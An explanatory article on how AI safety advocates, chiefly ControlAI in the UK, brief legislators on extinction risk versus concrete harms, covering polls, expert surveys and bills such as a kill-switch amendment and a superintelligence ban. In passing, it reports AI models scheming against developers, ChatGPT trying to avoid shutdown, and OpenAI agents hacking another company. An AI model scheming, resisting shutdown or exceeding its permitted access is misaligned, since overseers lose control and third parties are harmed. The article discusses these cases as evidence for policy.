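# Extinction Risk or Concrete Harms: How AI Safety Advocates Make Their Case to Legislators

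## What choice do AI safety advocates face when they brief a lawmaker?

AI safety advocates press governments to pass laws against dangerous uses and kinds of artificial intelligence. Some work for organisations that worry mainly about future systems, others for children's charities or consumer groups, and most want rules that bind the companies building AI. They disagree about whether to tell a legislator at once that advanced AI could cause human extinction, or to begin with harms that AI already causes, such as fake nude pictures of schoolchildren. Those who begin with present harms sometimes go on to larger dangers. The disagreement sharpened in 2023, when the heads of the leading AI companies signed a public warning about extinction, and campaigners in the United Kingdom and the United States have since tried both approaches.

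### The meeting

An advocate usually gets one short meeting with a lawmaker. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes the 45-minute briefings she gave between late 2024 and May 2025 for ControlAI, a group that talks openly to UK legislators about extinction. She estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using programs like ChatGPT for small jobs such as help with a speech. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes.

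UK lawmakers have few staff. A member of the elected House of Commons (an MP) typically has three to five, many of whom work on constituents' problems. Members of the unelected House of Lords (peers) often have fewer, and some have none. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also have their own legislatures, which make law on subjects devolved to them by the Parliament in London. Their members have two to four staff each. In the UK Parliament, government ministers bring most of the bills that become law. An MP or peer outside government can bring a private member's bill, but few pass.

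Members of the US Congress, which is made up of the House of Representatives and the Senate, have larger staffs than British MPs. An advocate will often meet an aide instead of the member, and the aide usually covers several other subjects. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* reports that state legislatures acted on AI before Congress did, and that California's governor signed at least 17 bills on generative AI in 2024, though he vetoed a prominent one on the most advanced systems. A federal law can override state laws on the same subject (preemption), and in 2025 the House considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation.

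The lawmaker probably cannot check much of what the advocate claims. Suppose the advocate wants the lawmaker to support a law requiring developers of the most powerful AI systems to prove to a regulator that a system is safe before releasing it. The advocate could begin by saying, "The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all signed a warning that AI could lead to human extinction. I'd like to explain why, and what Parliament could do." Or the advocate could say, "Classmates of a teenage girl in New Jersey used AI to make nude pictures of her. Companies should have to show that their systems are safe before the public gets them."

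Both openings lead to the same request, but each leaves a gap in the argument for it. The extinction opening is about a machine nobody has built, and the lawmaker may know AI only from the chicken recipes. The New Jersey opening requires no imagination, but the program that makes such pictures may not be one of the most powerful systems, so a law that covers only those systems might not apply to it.

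### The two framings and the words they depend on

An extinction framing opens with the claim that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control away from humans. A concrete-harms framing, or harm-first pitch, opens with harms that are already happening or imminent, whether or not the advocate mentions larger risks later. The lead message is what the advocate says first.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "extinction" only in its biological sense, that no humans remain alive, which is narrower than people often assume. A disaster that killed billions or collapsed civilisation would fall short of that, because people live far apart and some depend little on modern infrastructure. An advocate who claims extinction therefore has more to prove than one who claims catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass death or very large damage. Many advocates mention permanent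 loss of human power alongside extinction, which broadens the claim again, and a listener may not notice the difference.

Most extinction arguments concern superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965, but his hopes for it depended on the machine remaining controllable, as *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes. Advocates who fear extinction doubt that it would. By loss of control they mean that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can reliably stop them. This can happen when a system pursues a goal people set by steps they did not want, even if it is not conscious and does not hate people. The Los Angeles Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), described a case from that summer in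 which about 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. The incident illustrates the mechanism, but it is a long way from agents that nobody can switch off, and further still from extinction.

The same incident also shows that the line between the two framings changes over time. In 2023, an advocate could describe loss of control only as a forecast. By late 2026, an advocate who led with concrete harms could begin with agents that had broken into a real company, then move to superintelligence in two or three sentences.

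### Five things that the dispute runs together

Arguments about the right pitch often treat an advocate's whole position as one thing. At least five separate matters are in play:

- what the advocate believes is the greatest danger;
- what the advocate says first;
- what the advocate discloses when a legislator asks;
- what the advocate asks the legislator to do;
- what ends up in the text of the bill.

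John Sherman, who runs the US nonprofit GuardRail Now, shares ControlAI's main fear but disagrees about what to say first. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes him as saying "My primary concern is x-risk", meaning existential risk, but he thinks campaigners must take "side roads" through worries about children, jobs and data centres. He says this on the record, so a legislator who wondered about his motives could find out. The charge of dishonesty fits Sherman far less than it would fit an advocate who opened with deepfakes and, when asked, denied any fear of extinction.

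Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, links these items more closely. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* he objects to people who hide their views and talk about job loss or AI-assisted bioterrorism instead. He objects partly on grounds of honesty, but he also argues that the remedies differ. Rules that make sense against deepfakes, he says, would not stop a company from building superintelligence, although he grants some overlap. This second argument is about what advocates ask lawmakers to do, and it would hold even if every advocate were candid. It has a limit, though, because an advocate can open with a deepfake and still ask for controls on superintelligence, even if the transition is awkward.

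A bill may not use the language of the pitch. Legislators need terms that a court can apply, so a law written with extinction in mind may never mention it and may instead specify a number of deaths or an amount of damage. If a chatbot law passes after a pitch that led with concrete harms, its passage is evidence about that pitch combined with that request. It remains unknown how the same legislators would have responded to a pitch that opened with extinction, or to a request to restrain superintelligence.

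### Tactic or priority

Many people who lead with present harms care about those harms for their own sake. In *When Big Tech Wins, Kids Lose*, a young writer for the US children's advocacy group Common Sense Media opens the case against AI with the New Jersey girl and a similar victim in Texas, then turns to companion chatbots, and calls the dangers "not some prophecy for tomorrow". In Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, the child-safety advocates want strict age checks because minors are their first concern. One of them, Weiss, is glad that attention to children has made safety a subject in AI policy alongside the race with China, but he would presumably want the age checks anyway.

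Researchers on discrimination, surveillance and labour hold a similar priority for different reasons. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures and an angry reply from researchers who thought it neglected harm the industry was already doing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) examined the dispute in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* and concluded that dividing people into two camps is misleading. People on the supposed sides overlap, disagree among themselves and support many of the same policies. The usual labels add to the confusion. "Near-term" is a poor name for bias and inequality, which will last for the foreseeable future, and reserving "safety" for extinction risk implies that being wronged by a biased police system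 is not a safety problem.

Some groups openly hold both concerns. In Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI, a US nonprofit, describes "two big buckets", one for acute harms and the other for existential and long-term risks.

A legislator may hear nearly the same opening from all of these people, and their differences are likely to appear only when someone offers a compromise. A law that protects minors and leaves the most advanced systems alone is a success for a child-safety group, but at best a first step for an advocate who raised child safety as a way to introduce extinction risk. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that he worries about this in a broad popular movement, because existential risk could be the issue that gets dropped.

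### The sentence of May 2023

Advocates who open with extinction usually rely on the *Statement on AI Risk* rather than on their own authority. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released it on 30 May 2023. Apart from a preamble, the statement is one sentence. It calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as nuclear war and pandemics. The preamble is more than twice as long, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

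The statement's signatories matter more than its wording. The New York Times article *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) reported more than 350 at release, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bill Gates and Ted Lieu, a member of the US House, also signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for work on neural networks. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them and led AI research at Meta at the time, did not sign, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders were missing.

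García Martínez says that if she tells a legislator on her own account that AI poses an extinction risk, the legislator asks how, and she has to prove it as a stranger from a campaign group. If she instead hands over the statement and its list of signatories, the legislator asks why such people would sign it. Some legislators answer that chief executives talk up their product to attract investors. She then points to the scientists who signed, particularly Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks.

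The statement's signatories gave no probability or date, described no mechanism and endorsed no law. An advocate who cites it to request binding regulation has to make the rest of the argument. In the press release, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks to deal with at the same time as the risk of extinction.

The statement on AI extinction was meant to change what people felt able to say. Its preamble says that concerns about the most severe risks are hard to voice, and that one aim is to create common knowledge, meaning that people know a fact and also know that others know it. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post announcing the release, expresses hope that the statement will move the subject further into the Overton window, the range of positions a politician can voice without seeming extreme. One reader replied to the post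 that he almost always shows government officials a slide with the statement's full text and selected names.

By September 2026, insiders were speaking much more bluntly in public. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Los Angeles Times reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 per cent. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. But an elected politician who repeats these researchers' warnings takes a different kind of risk than they do.

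### Why experts disagree

Published estimates of existential risk from AI range from LeCun's figure of effectively zero to computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99 per cent (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*).

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. In 2023 it asked about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", a question reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report by Portfolio. Across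 three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a chance of at least one in ten.

An advocate can fairly tell a legislator that about half of the researchers who answered saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. It would be wrong to say that half of AI experts expect a 10 per cent risk of extinction, because the question included disempowerment and only about one in ten of those invited replied. Employees of the leading companies were probably under-represented too, since those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list. The answers also varied with the wording of the question. In the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance, depending on how they asked. Critics argue in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates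 Apocalyptic Risks* that asking such questions promotes the idea being measured.

Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning to find out what beliefs lie behind the numbers, and found two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can turn off if it misbehaves. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives toward self-preservation and control. Respondents rated the statement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. Academics averaged 2.93 and AI safety researchers averaged 1.29, although only about ten respondents were AI safety researchers. Bristow and colleagues likewise trace the disagreement partly to how likely people think it is that AI agents will escape control.

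The clusters agreed on more than their rhetoric suggests. About 77 per cent of the whole sample thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, even though 43 per cent called those risks overstated.

Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about safety research. Sixty-three per cent of the sample had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the prediction that AI systems with quite different goals will pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding shutdown. Field takes the link between knowledge and worry as a reason to teach the concepts first. But people who already fear AI are also more likely to read about it, and a survey taken at one point in time cannot show whether the knowledge or the worry came first.

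## How does ControlAI present extinction risk to UK parliamentarians?

ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, and its meetings with legislators are part of a wider scheme, the Direct Institutional Plan. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* sets out two steps. First, campaigners draft policies that would stop companies from building superintelligence or the technologies that lead to it. Then they go to everyone with a part in the democratic process, including lawmakers, ministers, civil servants and journalists, explain the danger and ask each person to take a position. The policies include:

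- a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence;
- a prohibition on certain dangerous capabilities, such as automated AI research and hacking;
- a rule that companies must show that an AI will not use forbidden capabilities before they run it;
- licences for advanced AI development.

ControlAI hopes that countries will pass such laws one at a time and eventually agree a treaty. It calls this plan "simple, obvious even" and invites any citizen or organisation to carry it out independently.

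ControlAI is open about extinction risk on principle. Its *Designing the DIP* argues that for more than a decade, people who feared superintelligence told insiders one thing and governments another. Its example is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an influential paper by Amodei, Christiano and others that discusses accidents in technical terms and never mentions extinction. It argues that if everyone who knows about a risk keeps quiet, their silence is why nobody else takes it seriously. The example is weaker than the argument, because researchers writing for other researchers may have ordinary reasons to stay technical. ControlAI still draws a practical rule from the argument. Its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), says in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that the group tells lawmakers what is at stake "without mincing words".

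### Alfour's four stages

Gabriel Alfour, who originated the plan, divides the work into getting people's attention, informing them about the situation, persuading them to care about it, and getting them to act. ControlAI gets attention through advertisements aimed at the public and cold emails to politicians. Alfour says that it has spent most of its effort on attention and information and is now moving to action. It has mostly skipped persuasion, which he considers the easiest stage because people already want everyone to stay alive. He thinks the main problem is that most lawmakers have never heard the argument, while other AI policy groups worry about whether the subject is respectable.

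Alfour is probably right that lawmakers have heard little about the risk, since García Martínez found that most of those she met barely used AI. Whether persuasion is easy depends on what persuasion means. Alfour uses the word to mean getting people to care about extinction, and people do care about that. But someone can understand Hinton's fears, care about human survival and still think he is wrong. Alfour's scheme has no separate stage for convincing people that the risk is real, yet García Martínez spends much of her briefing, and nearly all her replies to objections, trying to do this.

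About one in three of the lawmakers whom García Martínez briefed up to May 2025 publicly backed the campaign. A year later the rate was closer to one in two, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Two members of a community that works with ControlAI wrote that assessment, and they declare the conflict of interest. The sign-up rate is an imperfect measure of how many lawmakers the briefings convinced, because some may have fully agreed but disliked publicity, and others may have signed with doubts.

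### Getting the meeting

García Martínez started by looking for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, which was slow and reached few people. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament, so she began writing to members without an introduction, and more of them agreed to talk than she expected. She thinks many valued a 45-minute explanation because they lacked the staff and time to get one elsewhere.

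She advises continuing to email parliamentarians who don't reply. Someone who has ignored two messages may just have had a full inbox, and the third may arrive at a better moment. She follows up relentlessly but politely, and says that nobody has been angry with her and some have thanked her. Before a meeting, she looks up what the member has said about AI in Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates. At the end of the meeting, she tries to remember to ask which colleague might also be interested.

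Cold emailing reaches far beyond the usual AI enthusiasts, but members who agree to spend 45 minutes hearing about AI risk are probably more curious, or more worried, than those who never reply. García Martínez describes the reactions only of those who agreed to meet.

### Why the list of names comes first

She begins with the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* and its list of signatories, and makes no claim of her own until the parliamentarian has read it. Some parliamentarians pick out names aloud ("Oh, there's even Bill Gates"). Others look surprised or uneasy that the people building the technology signed. She tells them she felt the same and asked herself what was driving the concern, then spends the rest of the briefing answering that question.

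The list is meant to shift some of the burden of proof from García Martínez to sceptical parliamentarians. To dismiss the claim, they now have to explain why such people would sign it, perhaps by showing that the signatories are mistaken or have an ulterior motive.

Citing expert signatories is a sensible way to start with listeners who cannot check the technical argument. Legislators also rely on experts about vaccines and submarines. But a list of signatories leaves out the experts who disagree, and it is easy to mistake the signatories for supporters of the group citing them. In December 2025, The Epoch Times' *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI* reported that Hinton and Bengio backed ControlAI's campaign, and the outlet had to publish a correction. The two had signed the 2023 statement that ControlAI cites.

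García Martínez also relies on authorities when she discusses loss of control. She cites the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led, and a speech by Peter Kyle, then technology secretary in the UK's Labour government, who said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic".

She also brings opinion polls, since parliamentarians have to choose among many causes and want to know what constituents think. In ControlAI's polling with YouGov, 79 per cent of the UK public supported creating an AI regulator and 87 per cent wanted developers to prove that systems are safe before release. These figures show that regulation is popular, but they are weaker evidence that voters share the fear of extinction, because someone worried about fraud could give the same answers. She carries recent newspaper articles too, which parliamentarians often ask to keep.

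### "Grown, not built"

García Martínez then explains how AI is made, and sums this up with the line "AI is grown, not built" from *The Compendium*, a 2024 document by Connor Leahy, Alfour and others. Programmers write ordinary software line by line and need to understand broadly how it works. A modern AI system is a neural network, a kind of program loosely inspired by the brain, which learns from patterns in huge amounts of data. Nobody writes the rules it follows, and looking inside it reveals little. She quotes Amodei's guess that people understand perhaps 3 per cent of how these systems work.

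The line is short because parliamentarians will have to repeat it when constituents and colleagues ask why they backed the campaign. García Martínez points out that they cannot reply, "It was a compelling pitch from nice people." A dense technical argument might persuade someone during the meeting but be forgotten by the next morning. She also avoids terms like "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking", and describes what they mean where she can.

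García Martínez turns to deception only after explaining that AI systems are "grown, not built". Her main example is *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, a 2024 paper that she presents with a video of under two minutes by Apollo Research and an article in The Times about ChatGPT trying to stop itself from being shut down. When some parliamentarians assume that a machine must be conscious or evil to scheme, she replies that it only has to work out, correctly, that its developer's intended strategy is not the best way to reach its own long-term goals. In her later account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she adds that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer had programmed such behaviour. The "grown, not built" explanation has to come first because it shows how a system can pick up a rule that nobody wrote or wanted.

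This part of the briefing gives the parliamentarian a mechanism as well as a list of worried people, but the mechanism only partly explains how AI could cause extinction. The paper's title claims that the models are capable of scheming, not that they often do it in ordinary use. A chatbot that deceives its users is also far from a system that could overpower governments. To believe that AI will get that far, the parliamentarian has to accept that capabilities will keep growing and that control will not keep up. With only 45 minutes, they mostly have to trust the signatories on this.

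### Bridges, drugs and aircraft

García Martínez compares AI with other risky industries to explain why its danger calls for a law. Engineers must show that a bridge can carry several times the heaviest load they expect. Drug companies run trials in several phases before a regulator approves a medicine. The Civil Aviation Authority certifies an aircraft before it carries passengers. If AI is comparably dangerous, its developers should also have to demonstrate safety first. Anyone who disagrees has to argue either that the existing standards are excessive or that AI is different. She finds that people usually understand the comparison quickly, and her main worry is that the conversation will turn to bridges and not return to AI.

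Engineers can test a bridge because they know what it will carry and what failure looks like, but nobody has an agreed test to show that humans could control an AI system much more capable than they are. A duty to prove superintelligence safe would therefore work much like a ban. ControlAI would be content with that, but a lawmaker who thinks they are only extending aviation rules to software might want that effect stated explicitly.

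The comparison also works for harms other than extinction. An advocate who opened with AI-generated nude pictures of schoolchildren could use it word for word, if the listener accepted that the harm was serious enough to justify testing before release.

### What supporters put their names to

Towards the end of a meeting, García Martínez asks for a public stance. One reason is that parliamentarians are polite and will not tell a visitor that the meeting was a waste of time. She therefore treats compliments as poor evidence and looks at whether the member backs the campaign, introduces a colleague or offers to sponsor an event. The other reason is to make support common knowledge among members. The web page for ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* invites MPs and peers to appear there with their names and photos, so the next member approached can see who has already taken the risk.

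The four-sentence campaign statement opens by reporting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The second sentence credits specialised AI, such as systems used in science and medicine, with boosting growth, innovation and public services. The third warns that superintelligent AI systems "would compromise national and global security". The last calls on the UK to secure AI's benefits and reduce its risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

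The carefully drafted statement uses the word "extinction" only to report what other people have said, and that report is accurate whatever the signatory thinks of the risk. In their own voice, supporters assert a danger to security, which politicians of any party can discuss without embarrassment. They assert it firmly, using "would" where many experts might prefer "could". The praise for specialised AI pre-empts the complaint that the campaign opposes technology or growth.

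Even the final request is for something Labour had already promised. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a page from a Christian policy charity, quotes the party's 2024 manifesto as promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour MPs could therefore sign to ask their own party to keep its promise, and opposition MPs to criticise it for not having done so.

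The text therefore supports some descriptions of the campaign better than others. Miotti describes a coalition of UK lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a national security threat, which is close to what they endorsed. García Martínez says that supporters acknowledged the concern that AI poses an extinction risk. That is fair if the emphasis is on "concern", but it would be an overstatement to say that each of them declared that AI might kill everyone.

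When ControlAI first showed the statement to several staffers and MPs, García Martínez recalls, they all told her, "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." Alfour says that policy experts gave similar warnings, and that some recommended talking about "downside risks" or current issues. ControlAI had previously campaigned on deepfakes. García Martínez admits that she believed the advice at times, but she kept "extinction" because leading experts described the danger that way and she did not think it was her place to change their message.

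The prediction was wrong, since more than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026. She learned from this to ask how many people are advising a change, and to want much more evidence before altering a central message than before altering a detail. Including the word did not prevent this support, but it is unclear whether it helped, because ControlAI did not offer a second group of parliamentarians the same text without it. It is also unclear how many would have signed a sentence that stated the extinction risk as their own view.

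### Objections and replies

García Martínez says it is fair to suspect that chief executives are hyping their products. But besides the scientists who signed, she points to current and former employees of the companies, some of whom were willing to forfeit millions of dollars in equity to speak publicly, and to members of OpenAI's safety teams who resigned after losing trust in the company. People willing to give up that much money are probably sincere rather than hyping a product, though they could still be wrong.

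The staffer who thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes held a relatively common view. Many people have encountered AI as a clumsy customer-service bot or as junk pictures on Facebook, and cannot see how it could threaten anyone. Parliamentarians who had asked ChatGPT for a speech in their own style were often surprised, but García Martínez did not find this enough to make superintelligence feel real. She jokes that one robot doing a backflip achieves more than any polished pitch. In practice, she gives real examples of worrying AI behaviour, which she says help only partially.

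That objection has probably become easier to answer since February 2026, when her two accounts end. In September, Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* could open with Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the OpenAI agents that had broken into another company that summer. Fresh warnings also matter for the briefing's opening, because Alfour had conceded earlier in the year that the 2023 statement was getting old and that the people involved had since become less explicit.

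Other parliamentarians accept the danger but see little hope of doing anything about it. They ask how governments could manage something as powerful as AI when they cannot even get videos of suicides off the internet. García Martínez agrees with the premise but replies that governments should act before a technology is released, because nobody can uninvent it afterwards. This is a good argument for acting early, but it is less persuasive to someone who doubts that a government could enforce a rule at any stage. That person would need to hear how inspectors would find a forbidden project and what they could do about it.

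One parliamentarian told her that if a company were developing an AI with unacceptable risks, its board would stop it, because "That is what boards are for!" She treats remarks like this as a sign of an assumption the person has never had to defend, and she asks about it. In this case, she asks whether boards always work perfectly to prevent harm. Most people see at once that they do not and become more willing to listen. This is an easy concession, and she still has to show that a regulator would do better. But the question keeps the meeting going, and she learns which belief was in the way. Otherwise, she might spend the remaining time explaining neural networks when the person's doubts are about company law.

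### The same message for every party

García Martínez found that party seldom explained how a meeting went, despite having expected Conservative and Labour members to react very differently. It mattered more whether a member had a background in computer science, was interested in problems that need many actors to cooperate, such as environmental ones, or had a child who worked in tech. Seniority also sometimes made more difference than party.

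She tells other advocates not to change the message to please a party. Members talk to one another, so an advocate who tells them different things will lose their trust. Her rule is "Don't make arguments others can't repeat." She chooses examples to suit the listener, but ControlAI's main claim and request stay the same. She suggests keeping about 80 per cent of the pitch fixed and using the rest to try new material, preferably on staffers, who ask more questions and give franker feedback. ControlAI is equally strict in the United States, where it states that it does not support policies that do not deal with extinction risk.

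If others can repeat a message, one of them will probably do so eventually. In the February 2026 article *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt, a peer, argues for an international pause. He begins with the demand for a prohibition from a broad coalition that included ControlAI. He then supports it much as García Martínez would, by citing other authorities: Amodei on AI that could destroy all life on earth, the head of the security service MI5, the UK's AI Security Institute and the latest International AI Safety Report. All of his sources were public, so he may have put the argument together himself.

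### "What can I do about it?"

Halfway through one briefing, a parliamentarian stopped García Martínez and said, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The parliamentarian could go home "very aware" and still have no idea what to do. An MP who hears about a poor bus service knows whom to write to, but superintelligence is a vast and rather distant issue that no single member can control. Since that briefing, García Martínez has raised possible next steps earlier in the meeting.

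Alfour makes the same point about action, his fourth stage. Most representatives can do very little alone, so ControlAI has to find something for each one to do. A supporter can question ministers, speak in a debate, write an article or propose an amendment, and ControlAI offers to advise on all the parliamentary work. Parliamentary lawyers also helped it draft a full bill, which it presented to the prime minister's office and offered to MPs as a private member's bill.

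ControlAI's request to parliamentarians has grown over time. The campaign statement calls for binding regulation, which could mean licences, safety tests or compulsory reporting. García Martínez says that as parliamentarians came to understand the issue, ControlAI moved the conversation towards a prohibition on superintelligence for the foreseeable future. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to that effect, which ControlAI had drafted. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on it alongside a similar proposal in the United States. The UK bill keeps to the language of security, defining superintelligence by its capacity to do serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom by rendering the authorities ineffective (quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026).

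ControlAI was open about seeking a ban, which the Direct Institutional Plan listed among its policies from the start. But parliamentarians who signed the campaign statement agreed to less than that, so their signatures do not show that they support a ban.

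## What has the UK campaign achieved, and what does that prove?

ControlAI began writing to UK parliamentarians in December 2024. By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed its campaign statement, according to lgonza and a co-author. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had 9 to 15 full-time employees during this time, but only about three worked on briefing UK politicians. The group held more than 160 meetings.

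The sign-up rate rose from about one in three in May 2025 to 48.5 per cent a year later. The later figure counts only politicians who did not already support the campaign when their meeting began, and it excludes those who signed by email, so it differs from 125 signatures divided by 160 meetings. If each of the 160 meetings was with a different unsigned politician, the rate implies about 78 signatures, so around 47 came by some other route. ControlAI's subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza credits these with only five to ten signatures. A fair number of politicians therefore seem to have signed without first attending a briefing.

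The rise from a third to a half could be due to better briefings, a longer list of names that reassured people, or more news coverage of AI. García Martínez's earlier figure may also not reflect the same exclusions. The rise was not caused by the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company, because all 125 signatures came before that month.

### Two debates in the Lords

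In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence, one about extinction risk and the other about a possible moratorium. In the 8 January debate (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026), a peer mentioned a film in which an AI stops people from unplugging it, then asked the government to say publicly that superintelligence "poses an extinction threat to humanity", prevent its development in the UK, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it.

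This goes well beyond the campaign statement, which only reports other people's warnings about extinction. At least one parliamentarian was willing to make the claim themselves, on the record. But ministers had already accepted part of the case. In a written answer for the government in November 2025, Baroness Lloyd of Effra said there was considerable uncertainty about superintelligence but that the possibility of its development "must be taken seriously". She added that existing rules covered AI.

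### An emergency switch for data centres

On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who later introduced ControlAI's bill, tabled new clause 12 (NC12), an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI helped draft it, and 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru (the Welsh nationalist party) co-sponsored it. Computer Weekly described it as a "kill switch".

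The full text appears in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). NC12 would have allowed regulations giving a minister, the Secretary of State, power to shut down data centres or the AI systems running in them. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important computer network and that this posed a "catastrophic risk". The clause defined that as a reasonable likelihood of:

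- large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services;
- significant damage to national security, defence or intelligence;
- severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The minister would have had to explain a shutdown order to Parliament within seven days of giving it. Data-centre operators would have had to install the equipment to obey such an order and practise using it. Anyone whose premises or systems the government closed could have gone to the High Court. The minister would also have had to report every six months on possible causes of an emergency, including "superintelligent AI". ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* suggests that the amendment could have created the first legal definition of superintelligence anywhere.

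NC12 never mentions extinction, and an advocate who argued mainly from the risk of cyberattacks could have defended nearly all of it. Its emergency power covers AI systems "used or deployed" by a data centre, a phrase the clause defines as available to many people in the UK or to essential services. The power therefore probably wouldn't cover a dangerous system that a company was still testing in private. This gap matters more for extinction risk than for cyberattacks on today's services.

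The Commons had not considered NC12 by early June. On 16 June MPs debated it together with more than a dozen other new clauses, and Sobel spoke. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three votes that followed, none of them on NC12. MPs rejected proposals for a strategy on dependence on foreign technology, a register of hostile states and a limit on sharing data with countries that lack fair trials. They then passed the bill, which did not include NC12, without a vote.

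Sobel urged the Lords to take up the idea in the autumn, PoliticsHome reported. Peers proposed similar amendments, but the government rejected them in September. It argued that blocking dangerous models in Britain would achieve little if the same systems remained available or companies built them elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report. The objection has some force, because a British minister cannot switch off a data centre in Texas. But a shutdown could at least stop a copy running in London. It is unclear whether peers later forced a vote on their amendments.

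The government then tabled its own amendment to the same bill on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it is intended to help officials learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Smith (2026) considers what appears to be the same amendment much more sweeping. In her comment piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, she writes that it would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their products, wherever they are based. If she is right, ministers sought powers over foreign companies after rejecting the kill switch partly because AI crosses borders.

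### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP outside government make a short speech for a new law. The bill would ban developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence in the UK, control the "precursors" that could contribute to it, and commit the country to seeking an international ban.

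The definition describes superintelligence as a threat to national security that comes from an ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities, as quoted by Mondaq. A system's size, test scores and training compute do not matter. This is an advantage over a numerical limit, because a company cannot escape the ban by finding a way to build the same system with less computing power.

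Regulators would struggle to tell when a system meets the definition. They could not test a system before it exists, and letting a finished one try to overpower the authorities would be unsafe. Enforcement would therefore depend largely on the controls on precursors, and officials would have to decide which research and computing resources to restrict. The definition might also cover a system that most people would not call superintelligent, such as a specialised hacking program that could disable military communications. ControlAI might welcome this, but MPs would be voting on something different from a ban on machines that outthink people at nearly everything.

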